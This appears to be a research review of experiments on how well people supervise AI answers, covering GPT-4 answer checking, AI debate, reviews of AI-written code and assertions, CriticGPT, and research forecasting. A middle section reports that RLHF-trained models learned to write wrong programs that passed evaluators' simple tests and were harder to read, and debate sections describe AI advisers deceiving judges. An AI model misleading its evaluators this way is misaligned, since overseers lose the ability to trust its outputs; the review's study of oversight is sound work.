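Seven minutes with a chatbot and no other sources is a poor test of careful checking. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The questions covered the same fields as before, but the Lojban ones now asked which of two translations was better. For each question, participants read a long answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received a list of six things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer.

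Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so neither group beat GPT-4's 75%. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI output and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more than those in the main experiment. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of discrimination here. Participants would be right about 74% of the time if they approved 95% of GPT-4's right answers and 89% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.06. They would have about the same accuracy if they approved 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.26.

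Participants rated themselves more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some help in telling the two apart. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase on wrong answers to confirmation bias: participants seem to have become surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

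Many participants also treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." That inference is sound only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake, and here it often would not have. Specialists reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

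The ten people who worked without AI may have been more useful as supervisors than their accuracy suggests, because GPT-4 had no influence on their answers. If they were right 73% of the time both where GPT-4 was right and where it was wrong, using their answers to check GPT-4's would give a discrimination of 0.46. The true figure is probably lower, since questions that GPT-4 gets wrong are likely to be difficult for people too. Ten people are also too few to establish the figure. A useful experiment would test whether evaluators discriminate better if they research a question before they see the AI's answer.

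Three-quarters of the questions in both experiments were about law or surgery, so the results also indicate how well lay readers judge an AI's legal and medical answers. Of the 116 people in the second experiment, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, but neither made a significant difference to the results. A patient or client reading real advice has a harder task in one respect, because they may have to notice that the advice leaves something out, whereas the participants knew that one of two stated answers was right.

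Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach AI models the methods of people who checked well. They showed participants' conversations to GPT-3.5 and told it to imitate their questioning on 72 similar questions. The best participant's conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because long exchanges gave the model more chances to reconsider. Training GPT-4o, a later model, on the browsing records of the two best researchers did not improve its performance.

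### Two advisers who argue opposite answers

Reading arguments for both answers was a minimal form of debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI advisers argue for opposite answers to a judge who knows less than they do. If one adviser lies, the other knows enough to expose the lie. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, the honest side should tend to win, and training AI systems to win debates should make them more truthful.

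Experiments on debate usually compare it with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser will also be right half the time, so deference can't raise the guess-corrected score as it raised raw accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' experiments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether judges could answer difficult questions about science fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset without reading the stories. The advisers, many of them from New York University's debating team, had read the story and could show the judge short quotations that software had verified. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. By the end of a debate, they had seen an average of only 3.5% of the story.

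In 52% of the cases that judges got wrong with a single adviser, they failed to get the decisive passage from an adviser who was hiding it. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side overlooked evidence it could have used. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges at the time. When it defended the wrong answer alone, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person did.

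A stronger model gave a different result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that the same model rated most persuasive. Their human judges, trained over several weeks, were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Judges' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. When they only read the debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. A developer could train a model on those high-confidence answers and discard the rest.

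The judges in both experiments had no prior beliefs about the stories because they hadn't read them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who did have prior beliefs about the topic: 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. They judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

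Hearing from a single adviser changed many judges' answers but did not make them more accurate overall. In the pooled results of the 448 sessions that Rahman and colleagues report, judges corrected a mistaken first answer in 79 sessions and abandoned a right one in 85. They were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a discrimination of 0.21. These rates are nearly the same as in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, which used different questions, a different model and different participants. The judges' own first answers had a guess-corrected score of 0.23, so hearing the adviser did not improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

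### Whether judges need something they can verify

The table compares the debate experiments, again with guess-corrected scores in brackets. Michael and colleagues' judges started at about 50% because nearly all of them rated the two answers about equally likely before the debate.

| Advisers and subject | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden story | about 50% (0) | 74% (0.48) | 84% (0.68) |
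| GPT-4, hidden story | about 50% (0) | 80% (0.60) | 78% (0.56) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, hidden story | 60% (0.20) | 78% (0.56) | 88% (0.76) |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 61–63% (about 0.25) | 60% (0.20) | 70% (0.40) |

Except with GPT-4, adding an opponent raised accuracy by about ten points in every experiment, including the one without a hidden story. A single adviser who lied half the time still raised accuracy by at least 18 points when there were certified quotations from a story, but a similar adviser did not raise accuracy on COVID-19 claims. This suggests that most of the improvement over unaided judgment in the story experiments came from the quotations, and that the opponent added a smaller benefit that does not depend on them.

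The comparison is imperfect because the COVID-19 judges also had beliefs to defend and had less training. Khan and colleagues tested the role of quotations more directly by removing them, and accuracy fell both in debates and with a single adviser. Accuracy was highest when judges saw quotations without arguments, since any free text gave the dishonest side room to mislead. However, the judges in this test were AI models, and human judges might have reacted differently. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can supply verified evidence, noting that without it a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true.

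It is unclear how much certified quotations would help on a superhuman task. Certification shows that a sentence is in the source, but the judge still has to understand what it implies. That is easy with a short story, because the judge can read English as well as the advisers can. A non-specialist may not understand a sentence from a paper on protein chemistry, even if it is genuine and relevant. The judges in the story experiments had read less than their advisers but could reason about the evidence once they saw it. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both say that results could differ if there were a gap in reasoning ability between judges and advisers.

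### When a human check improves on the AI's answer

Assistance adds information if it makes people's approval depend more on whether the answer is right, but it merely transmits the AI's opinion if people approve more of right and wrong answers alike. Participants' discrimination was about 0.2 when they heard from one AI system and had no text to check it against. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it was 0.16 for people who saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers.

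Whether a check with this much discrimination improves the final answers depends on the AI's accuracy. When a question has two possible answers, overruling the AI helps only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants rejected about 18% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. The table shows what would happen if people with these rates had the final say over models of different accuracy.

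| AI's accuracy | Accuracy after people overrule it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 64% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 95% | 80% |

The break-even point is a model accuracy of about 68%. Anthropic's model was below it and GPT-3.5 was above it, which could account for much of the difference between the two studies even if their participants were equally good at checking. In practice the rates would shift, because people who know that a model is nearly always right probably reject fewer of its answers. Debate raises the break-even point but doesn't eliminate it. Judges who are right 88% of the time, whichever side is honest, would still lower the accuracy of a model that was right on 95% of the same questions. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges more than just seeing a frontier model's own answer and its reasons.

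Training labels do not have to be more accurate than the model. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, labels are good enough if labelers approve correct answers even slightly more often than wrong ones and their errors are random. Errors are hard to keep random when labelers defer to the AI, because people who trust the same explanation will tend to approve the same wrong answers.

A checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can also change as the AI gets more persuasive. When Khan and colleagues selected for persuasive arguments from an adviser with no opponent, AI judges became less accurate, because the selection helped the wrong side more than the right one. In debates, the same selection made the judges more accurate. Training on human approval also selects for persuasive answers, and usually no opponent points out their flaws.

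## Programmers judging code under a time limit

In 2024, researchers asked computing students to judge whether AI-written programs were correct. The students could run and test the programs, and their judgments were right about 69% of the time. After the researchers trained the AI model on a reward that imitated the students' checks, the students' accuracy fell to 54%, although the model's programs were correct about as often as before.

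Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested here whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. One small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, wrote solutions to algorithmic programming problems from the APPS collection. Each problem has 34 unit tests on average, and each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The other small open model, Llama 2 7B, answered two-option questions about the long passages in QuALITY and argued for its choice.

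Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Another 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They paid more for correct judgments. Each group judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

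As developers usually do, the researchers trained the models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. For passages, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on the judges' verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There was no comparable collection of verdicts for code. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

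The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on code. On passages, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with the task-specific reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with the general one. The table shows the corresponding accuracies, with guess-corrected scores in brackets.

| Task and reward | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
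|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, two simplest tests | 68.7% (0.37) | 54.3% (0.09) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Passages, task-specific | 57.1% (0.14) | 41.5% (−0.17) | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 59.2% (0.18) | 51.8% (0.04) | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The guess-corrected scores for code need a check, because most of the programs were wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, measured the untrained model's accuracy at 35%. If a is the share of right programs that evaluators approved, then before training

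0.313 = 0.35 × (1 − a) + 0.65 × 0.296

which gives a = 0.66 and a discrimination of 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.10 after training. Using the reported 14-point rise in overall approval instead gives 0.14. Both estimates are rough, partly because Wen and colleagues calculated the approval of wrong outputs only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Either way, the students went from a useful partial signal to roughly the cutoff for near-chance supervision.

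On passages, evaluators started close to the cutoff. With the general reward, their accuracy ended up indistinguishable from guessing, and with the task-specific reward it fell to 41.5%, worse than guessing. The margin of error for 250 judgments is at least six points either way, so the labels given under the task-specific reward were probably wrong more often than right. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a model trained on labels like these gets worse. A developer who knew that the labels were reversed could flip them, but would need correct answers to find out.

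### How simple tests lost their value

A test separates correct programs from incorrect ones only if the incorrect ones tend to fail it. Suppose 35 of 100 programs are correct and all 35 pass an evaluator's tests. If 20 of the 65 incorrect programs also pass, 64% of the programs that pass are correct (35 of 55). If training raises the number of incorrect programs that pass from 20 to 50, that share falls to 41% (35 of 85), even though the evaluator works exactly as before.

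In the experiment, before the model was trained, its wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, a program passed four tests and fully convinced the evaluator, but passed only 26.8% of the problem's full test suite.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, more tangled control flow, and fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators worked at least as hard as before, spending an average of 558 seconds per program, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests.

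The evaluators also seem to have shared many of their errors. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, 0.59 with the two-test reward and only 0.49 with the program's actual correctness. If correctness were the only thing two evaluators' verdicts had in common, they would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual correlation of 0.63 suggests that evaluators tended to misjudge the same programs, so a majority vote would have removed only some of the errors.

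For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, rewarding only programs that passed every test. The models then wrote correct programs more often, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose much less than under the original reward. This suggests that most of the original rise came from the gap between that reward and true correctness.

### Objections to the training setup

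Chandna and colleagues examined the code behind the experiment and concluded that the training on passages was unrealistic. The software cut each story to about 480 tokens (word fragments), roughly a tenth of its average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, because the reward could favour only answers that sounded plausible.

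They repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and the full story, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

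Wen and colleagues defended these limits as part of the design, arguing that truncation is common in training software, that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that people with little time cannot check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentions these choices, and that judges in the earlier debate experiments at least had verified quotations.

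The reply justifies using an evaluator who cannot check the story, but not hiding the story from the model. The usual worry about superhuman tasks is that the model knows the answer and the evaluator doesn't. In this experiment neither knew, so the passage results are weak evidence about how a knowledgeable model would respond to training on human approval.

The code experiment has milder problems. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The objections don't undermine the human measurements, in which ten trained students came close to chance on programs optimised to pass simple tests. It is still uncertain how often ordinary training produces such programs,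 especially when the reward comes from real people who also read the code.

### Developers checking assertions with known defects

More recent experiments gave developers AI-written material with known defects, without first training a model against them. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't true. Some researchers have proposed that developers review assertions instead of whole AI-written programs, because assertions are much shorter.

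The researchers paired each of 26 short functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion, written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant judged ten assertions in an online survey, spending about two minutes on each. Participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, a difference (discrimination) of 0.23.

The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a developer could not have used it to identify the reliable labels. They also took less time on average to accept an incorrect assertion (97 seconds) than to reject one (123 seconds).

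The errors clustered on particular functions. For follow-up interviews, Kaufman and colleagues chose the three functions with the largest gaps between people's accuracy on the correct assertion and on the incorrect one, and two with the smallest.

| Function | Correct assertion approved | Incorrect assertion approved | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | 92% | 90% | 0.02 |
| match_parens | 18% | 18% | 0.01 |
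| has_close_elements | 77% | 82% | −0.05 |
| any_int | 82% | 25% | 0.57 |
| choose_num | 61% | 40% | 0.21 |

Only about 14 people judged each assertion, and the first three functions are extreme cases. Still, people could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones on those three, while they did well on any_int. Most people approved both assertions on common and has_close_elements, and most rejected both on match_parens. A majority vote would have made these verdicts more uniform but no more accurate.

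The function called common returns the elements that two lists share, listing each only once. The incorrect assertion keeps duplicates from the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Nine out of ten people missed this error, which anyone can see by trying a list with a repeated number.

In the interviews, ten other programmers explained their reasoning while judging assertions for these five functions. They often compared the assertion clause by clause with the function's description, which works if the assertion omits a requirement but not if a clause looks right and behaves wrongly. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, they used an example that would make it fail, and in 14 of those 18 the example confirmed an existing suspicion. The programmers therefore seem to have looked for counterexamples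 mainly when they already had doubts.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may accept AI-generated suggestions too readily. Labelling code as AI-generated may not be enough to change this. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, found that reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated but scrutinised it no more closely. Humans wrote all the code, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label but does not measure how well people detect an AI's mistakes.

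### Longer programs and more experienced reviewers

Longer programs give reviewers more places to miss a defect, but the evidence on length is thin. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small human-written programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 problems. Reviewers working without AI found a median of 50% of the problems. Most of the problems concerned quality, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, so this figure doesn't measure how often reviewers detect programs that give wrong results. The study also had no defect-free programs on which to measure false alarms.

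The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of the program, the type of problem and the reviewer. The odds of finding a problem in the text-processing program (426 lines in Python, 509 in Java) were about an eighth of those in the maze generator (75 and 164 lines). For example, if reviewers found 70% of the problems in the maze generator, they would find about 23% in the text-processing program. The odds for the stopwatch program, also long, were a quarter of those for the maze generator, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

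Length was probably not the only cause, because reviewers did at least as well on a to-do list program of about 200 lines as on the maze generator. To isolate the effect of length, a test would need to place the same defects in shorter and longer versions of the same program. Even the longest program here was tiny compared with the million lines that Burns and colleagues imagine.

Experience made little difference among people who could already program. Tufano and colleagues' estimate implies that ten more years of programming multiply the odds of finding a problem by 0.84, with a 95% range of about 0.55 to 1.30. At the top of that range, a reviewer who finds 50% of the problems would find about 57% after another decade. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that general experience, skill in Python or experience writing assertions predicted accuracy.

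Expertise may still help in reviewing code. Both experiments used small, self-contained programs that required little specialist knowledge, so experienced people had few chances to use what they knew. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users who could not program struggled to identify safety-critical flaws in an AI's data analysis, even though the researchers had primed them to distrust it. Most missed that the AI had ignored seasonal variation when analysing peak sales, a mistake that their knowledge of marketing should have helped them catch. Nobody noticed that the AI had left out certain inputs it should have included.

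### Whether AI-written critiques help

An AI model can also help people by pointing out possible bugs. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers came from the group who labelled ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

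CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. Reviewers wrote more comprehensive reviews when they started from CriticGPT's critique than when they worked alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the help made no difference.

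Reviewers using CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. They mainly helped by removing false or trivial complaints, which CriticGPT made much more often than people did. The combined reviews still contained more of these complaints than reviews by people alone. All the code in these comparisons had bugs, so the results do not show how often a persuasive but false critique would lead someone to reject correct code. Without that rate, it is impossible to say how much CriticGPT improved people's ability to tell correct code from buggy code.

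The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it claimed to find a problem, they showed the answer and critique to another contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had claimed a problem, and some contractors may have believed a false critique. But it still suggests that ordinary human labels miss errors that people can recognise with the help of a critique.

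Tufano and colleagues found no such benefit for the problems they planted. Reviewers who started from a ChatGPT review found a median of 50% of these problems, the same as those working alone. ChatGPT's reviews already identified 42% of the problems on average, so people added few of their own. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. The extra issues in their final reviews were mostly minor. The researchers suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have written their own. This resembles the proposal that evaluators research a question before they see the AI's answer.

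In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, explanations were no better than critiques. Most assertions came with an AI-written comment on what they checked, but even accurate comments did not make participants significantly more accurate. Participants were right 54.3% of the time when the comment left out part of what the assertion required, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment, though this difference may be due to chance. They were significantly more confident with the incomplete comments.

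AI reviewers have improved since these experiments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on proposed changes to real software in which people had eventually confirmed a bug. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those that people had found only afterwards. Human reviewers had missed the second group, so a good AI critique could have alerted them to bugs they didn't know about.

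The benchmark counts a bug as caught if it appears among the AI's first five comments, so a human reviewer would still have to decide which comments to believe. It also includes only bugs that people eventually found, which may be easier to recognise than bugs nobody has noticed. The AI reviewers did worse on less severe bugs and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code.

AI and human reviewers also tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with 447 suggestions that people had made on 179 code changes. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the suggestions but raised many other issues. If most of those issues were real, people and AI would find more together than either does alone, but if many were trivial or false, reviewers would have to spend time dismissing them. Recent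 studies provide much more thorough measurements of what AI reviewers find than of whether they help people tell correct code from incorrect code.

### What running the code adds

Running a program can prove that it is wrong when reading the code leaves this uncertain. One wrong output on a valid input is enough, however convincing the code looks. A correct output is much weaker evidence that the program is right, because it may still fail on other inputs.

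How much evidence a pass provides depends on the choice of tests. One program that fooled an evaluator in Wen and colleagues' study passed 26.8% of the full test suite. The evaluator had written four tests, but they were too simple. The program would have had about a 0.5% chance (0.268⁴) of passing four tests drawn at random from a large set like the full suite. For rarer failures, the number of tests matters as well. A program that fails on 2% of inputs has about a 50% chance of passing 34 random tests, and an evaluator would need about 150 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

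Evaluators probably write simple tests because they have to know the right output. They can easily work out by hand what a program should do with three small numbers, but with a hundred thousand numbers they may need a correct program to find out. The APPS tests came from people who had no time limit. A superhuman program might solve a problem for which nobody has a reliable reference solution. Evaluators could then run it on difficult inputs, but they might not know whether the outputs were right.

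Even beginners can deal with faulty AI code when someone else supplies good tests. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course who asked GPT-4o-mini to write short programs. If the code was correct, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a subtle bug. The students could run the code against hidden tests, which showed them the failures, then edit it or ask the model again. About 90% of the 2,636 sessions succeeded.

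These students had a much easier job than Wen and colleagues' evaluators. They knew from the tests that the program was wrong and had an example of its behaviour, so they only had to find the cause. They also had a week for the assignment. The study had no comparison group without tests, so it cannot show how much of the students' success came from seeing the failures. The tests also relied on people who already knew what the programs should do.

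Tests can also miss an entire kind of failure, such as security flaws, which attackers find by looking for inputs the developer never considered. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) examines AI-assisted security repairs that pass the existing tests but leave the vulnerability in place. It therefore also checks each repair against an exploit, an input designed to take advantage of the flaw. This catches faulty repairs that ordinary tests would approve, but only for attacks that someone already knows how to carry out. A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input if someone has correctly specified what the program should do.

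Some programs are easier to test than to write because people can check the output directly. If a program outputs a route through a maze, an evaluator can follow the route without knowing how the program found it. But if the output is that no route exists, or that a route is the shortest, following one path is not enough, and an evaluator who has run the code must still work out whether its answer is correct.

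## Researchers predicting which experiment will succeed

Researchers who choose between proposed experiments have to judge them before there are any results, whereas someone evaluating a program can at least run it. In one study, 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field behind today's language models, predicted which of two ideas in their field would work better. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. In another test, specialists in physics, chemistry and biology predicted only about 20% of experimental results correctly, but they were right about three-quarters of the time on the results they considered most predictable.

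These judges worked in their own fields, so a lack of training cannot explain their errors. Experiments rather than other people's opinions determined the right answers. The task also resembles one that overseers of AI research would face, because AI systems can propose far more experiments than anyone can run. A prediction in the first study took about nine minutes, while implementing one research idea in a related project took experts 103 hours on average.

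Forecasting has a limit that checking a finished answer does not, because an experiment's result may depend on details that no description includes. Even an excellent judge would get some predictions wrong, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that the experts overlooked something. But if an AI model predicts the same results better, the descriptions must have contained information that the experts did not use.

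### Choosing the better of two ideas

Jiaxin Wen, who led the code experiment with computing students, also led the study of idea pairs, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The pairs came from conference papers that had tested both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the better idea was the one that won on more of them. For example, both ideas might be ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and the judge would predict which succeeds more often. The researchers collected 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older ones for training a model. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers over four rounds, and the rate of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

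The human comparison covered five popular topics, including reasoning and AI alignment, with five participants for each. Participants had written an average of 18.6 papers, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. Each judged 6 to 12 pairs and explained each choice. The table shows accuracy, with guess-corrected scores in brackets.

| Forecaster | 45 pairs judged by people | All 1,585 test pairs |
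|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 48.9% (−0.02) | not tested |
| Best researcher on each topic | 60.0% (0.20) | not tested |
| Trained AI system | 64.4% (0.29) | 77.0% (0.54) |

Wen and colleagues chose the best person on each topic using the same pairs on which they report that person's accuracy, so the 60% is not evidence that some of the researchers were skilled. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing by coin toss would be right on about 69% of them. The actual figure could easily be lower than that if the five people on a topic tended to make the same choices.

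The AI system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the outcomes of the 6,000 older pairs and given summaries of relevant earlier papers. Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored only 51.9% on the test pairs, but the scoring was stricter for models than for people. The researchers asked the model about each pair twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted it as wrong unless it chose the better idea both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so the model may have been better at the task before training than its score suggests.

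The training labels came from published experiments. The researchers in the human comparison could not have supplied labels nearly as good, but GPT-4.1 needed only a few thousand good labels to become a useful forecaster.

### What 45 pairs can establish

Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as challenging, but they sampled them by topic and give no criterion for difficulty. Unlike GPQA Diamond, the set was not selected for items that people had got wrong. The pairs may still be harder than average, since the trained system did worse on them than on the full test set. A system with 77% accuracy would have only about a 4% chance of scoring this low on 45 typical pairs.

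The sample is too small to estimate the experts' accuracy well. If the true accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) = 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the majority vote runs from about 35% to 63%, which means a guess-corrected score between −0.30 and 0.26. The vote could therefore be substantially misleading, or it could carry a modest but useful signal. It is very unlikely to be highly accurate. If votes were right three-quarters of the time, a result this low would occur less than once in a thousand such studies.

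The comparison with the AI system is also uncertain. The system got 29 pairs right and the majority vote got 22. If the two were equally accurate and made independent errors, they would differ by seven or more pairs about one time in six. The system's 77% on the full test set is much more reliable, but nobody measured how well people do on that set.

### Shared opinions that were wrong half the time

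The researchers agreed with the majority verdict on their pair 75.1% of the time. This overstates their agreement, because each person's own vote helps determine the majority. If five people toss coins, there are 32 equally likely outcomes. Two are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two, so the average person agrees with the majority

(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / (32 × 5) = 0.6875

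or 68.75% of the time. The actual agreement was only about six points higher, but coin tosses would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand studies of this size. The researchers must have had some opinions in common.

We can estimate how strong these shared opinions were by assuming that one idea in each pair is more appealing to researchers and that each person chooses it with the same probability. That probability would have to be 71% to produce the observed agreement. If the more appealing idea were always the better one, individuals would be right 71% of the time and a vote of five would be right 85% of the time. Votes were right only 48.9% of the time, so the more appealing idea seems to have been the worse one in about half of the pairs.

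This looks like systematic error, so asking more researchers would not help. Their agreement would also have been mistaken for knowledge if no experiments had been run to check it, as is usual with research proposals.

Mathematical complexity may be partly what misled them. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, and found that complexity often misled people but not the trained system. They also suspected that people might favour recent ideas, long descriptions or the names of famous laboratories, so they tested the system for these biases and found only a slight preference for longer descriptions.

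The sample is small, so the shared opinions might be somewhat better than this calculation suggests. But even if the majority vote's true accuracy were 63%, the top of the confidence interval, one researcher would be right only about 58% of the time under the same model. That is a guess-corrected score of 0.16, a little above the cutoff for near-chance supervision.

### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

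AI research might be unusually hard to predict, since its methods change quickly and often lack a good theory. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists in older sciences. Its 405 questions describe experiments published after March 2025, and the specialists had to predict the results. For example, given a description of a study of two species of capuchin monkey, they had to predict which is more socially tolerant and which is better at solving puzzles to get food.

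Each question went to a specialist in a relevant area, and about three-quarters of the specialists had a doctorate. The specialists answered each question twice, first from the description of the experiment alone and then with notes on earlier findings. They were right 20.2% of the time without the notes and 21.0% with them. Without notes, accuracy was lowest in chemistry, at 8.8%, compared with 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics.

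The overall figure combines questions with very different chance levels, so it has no single place on the guess-corrected scale.

| Type of answer | Questions | Experts right | Chance level | Guess-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of three or four options | 162 | 26.5% | 25–33% | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Short written answer | 131 | 22.1% | near 0 | about 0.22 |
| Number | 112 | 8.9% | near 0 | about 0.09 |

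On the multiple-choice questions, the experts did no better than guessing. Reviewers had made sure that the wrong options were scientifically plausible, which probably made them hard to rule out. The scores for written and numerical answers are low partly because the marking was strict. A written answer had to meet every criterion on a list, and the experts would have scored 36% with partial credit. A numerical answer had to fall within a fairly narrow range around the measured value.

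### Using experts' own ratings to filter their labels

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how well someone could predict each result without running the experiment. The table shows how accurate their first answers were at each rating. The numbers of right answers are calculated from the percentages that Sehwag and colleagues report.

| Rated predictability | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
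|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 65 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 135 | 8 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |
| 4 | 107 | 29 | 27.1% |
| 5 (highest) | 49 | 37 | 75.5% |
| All | 405 | 82 | 20.2% |

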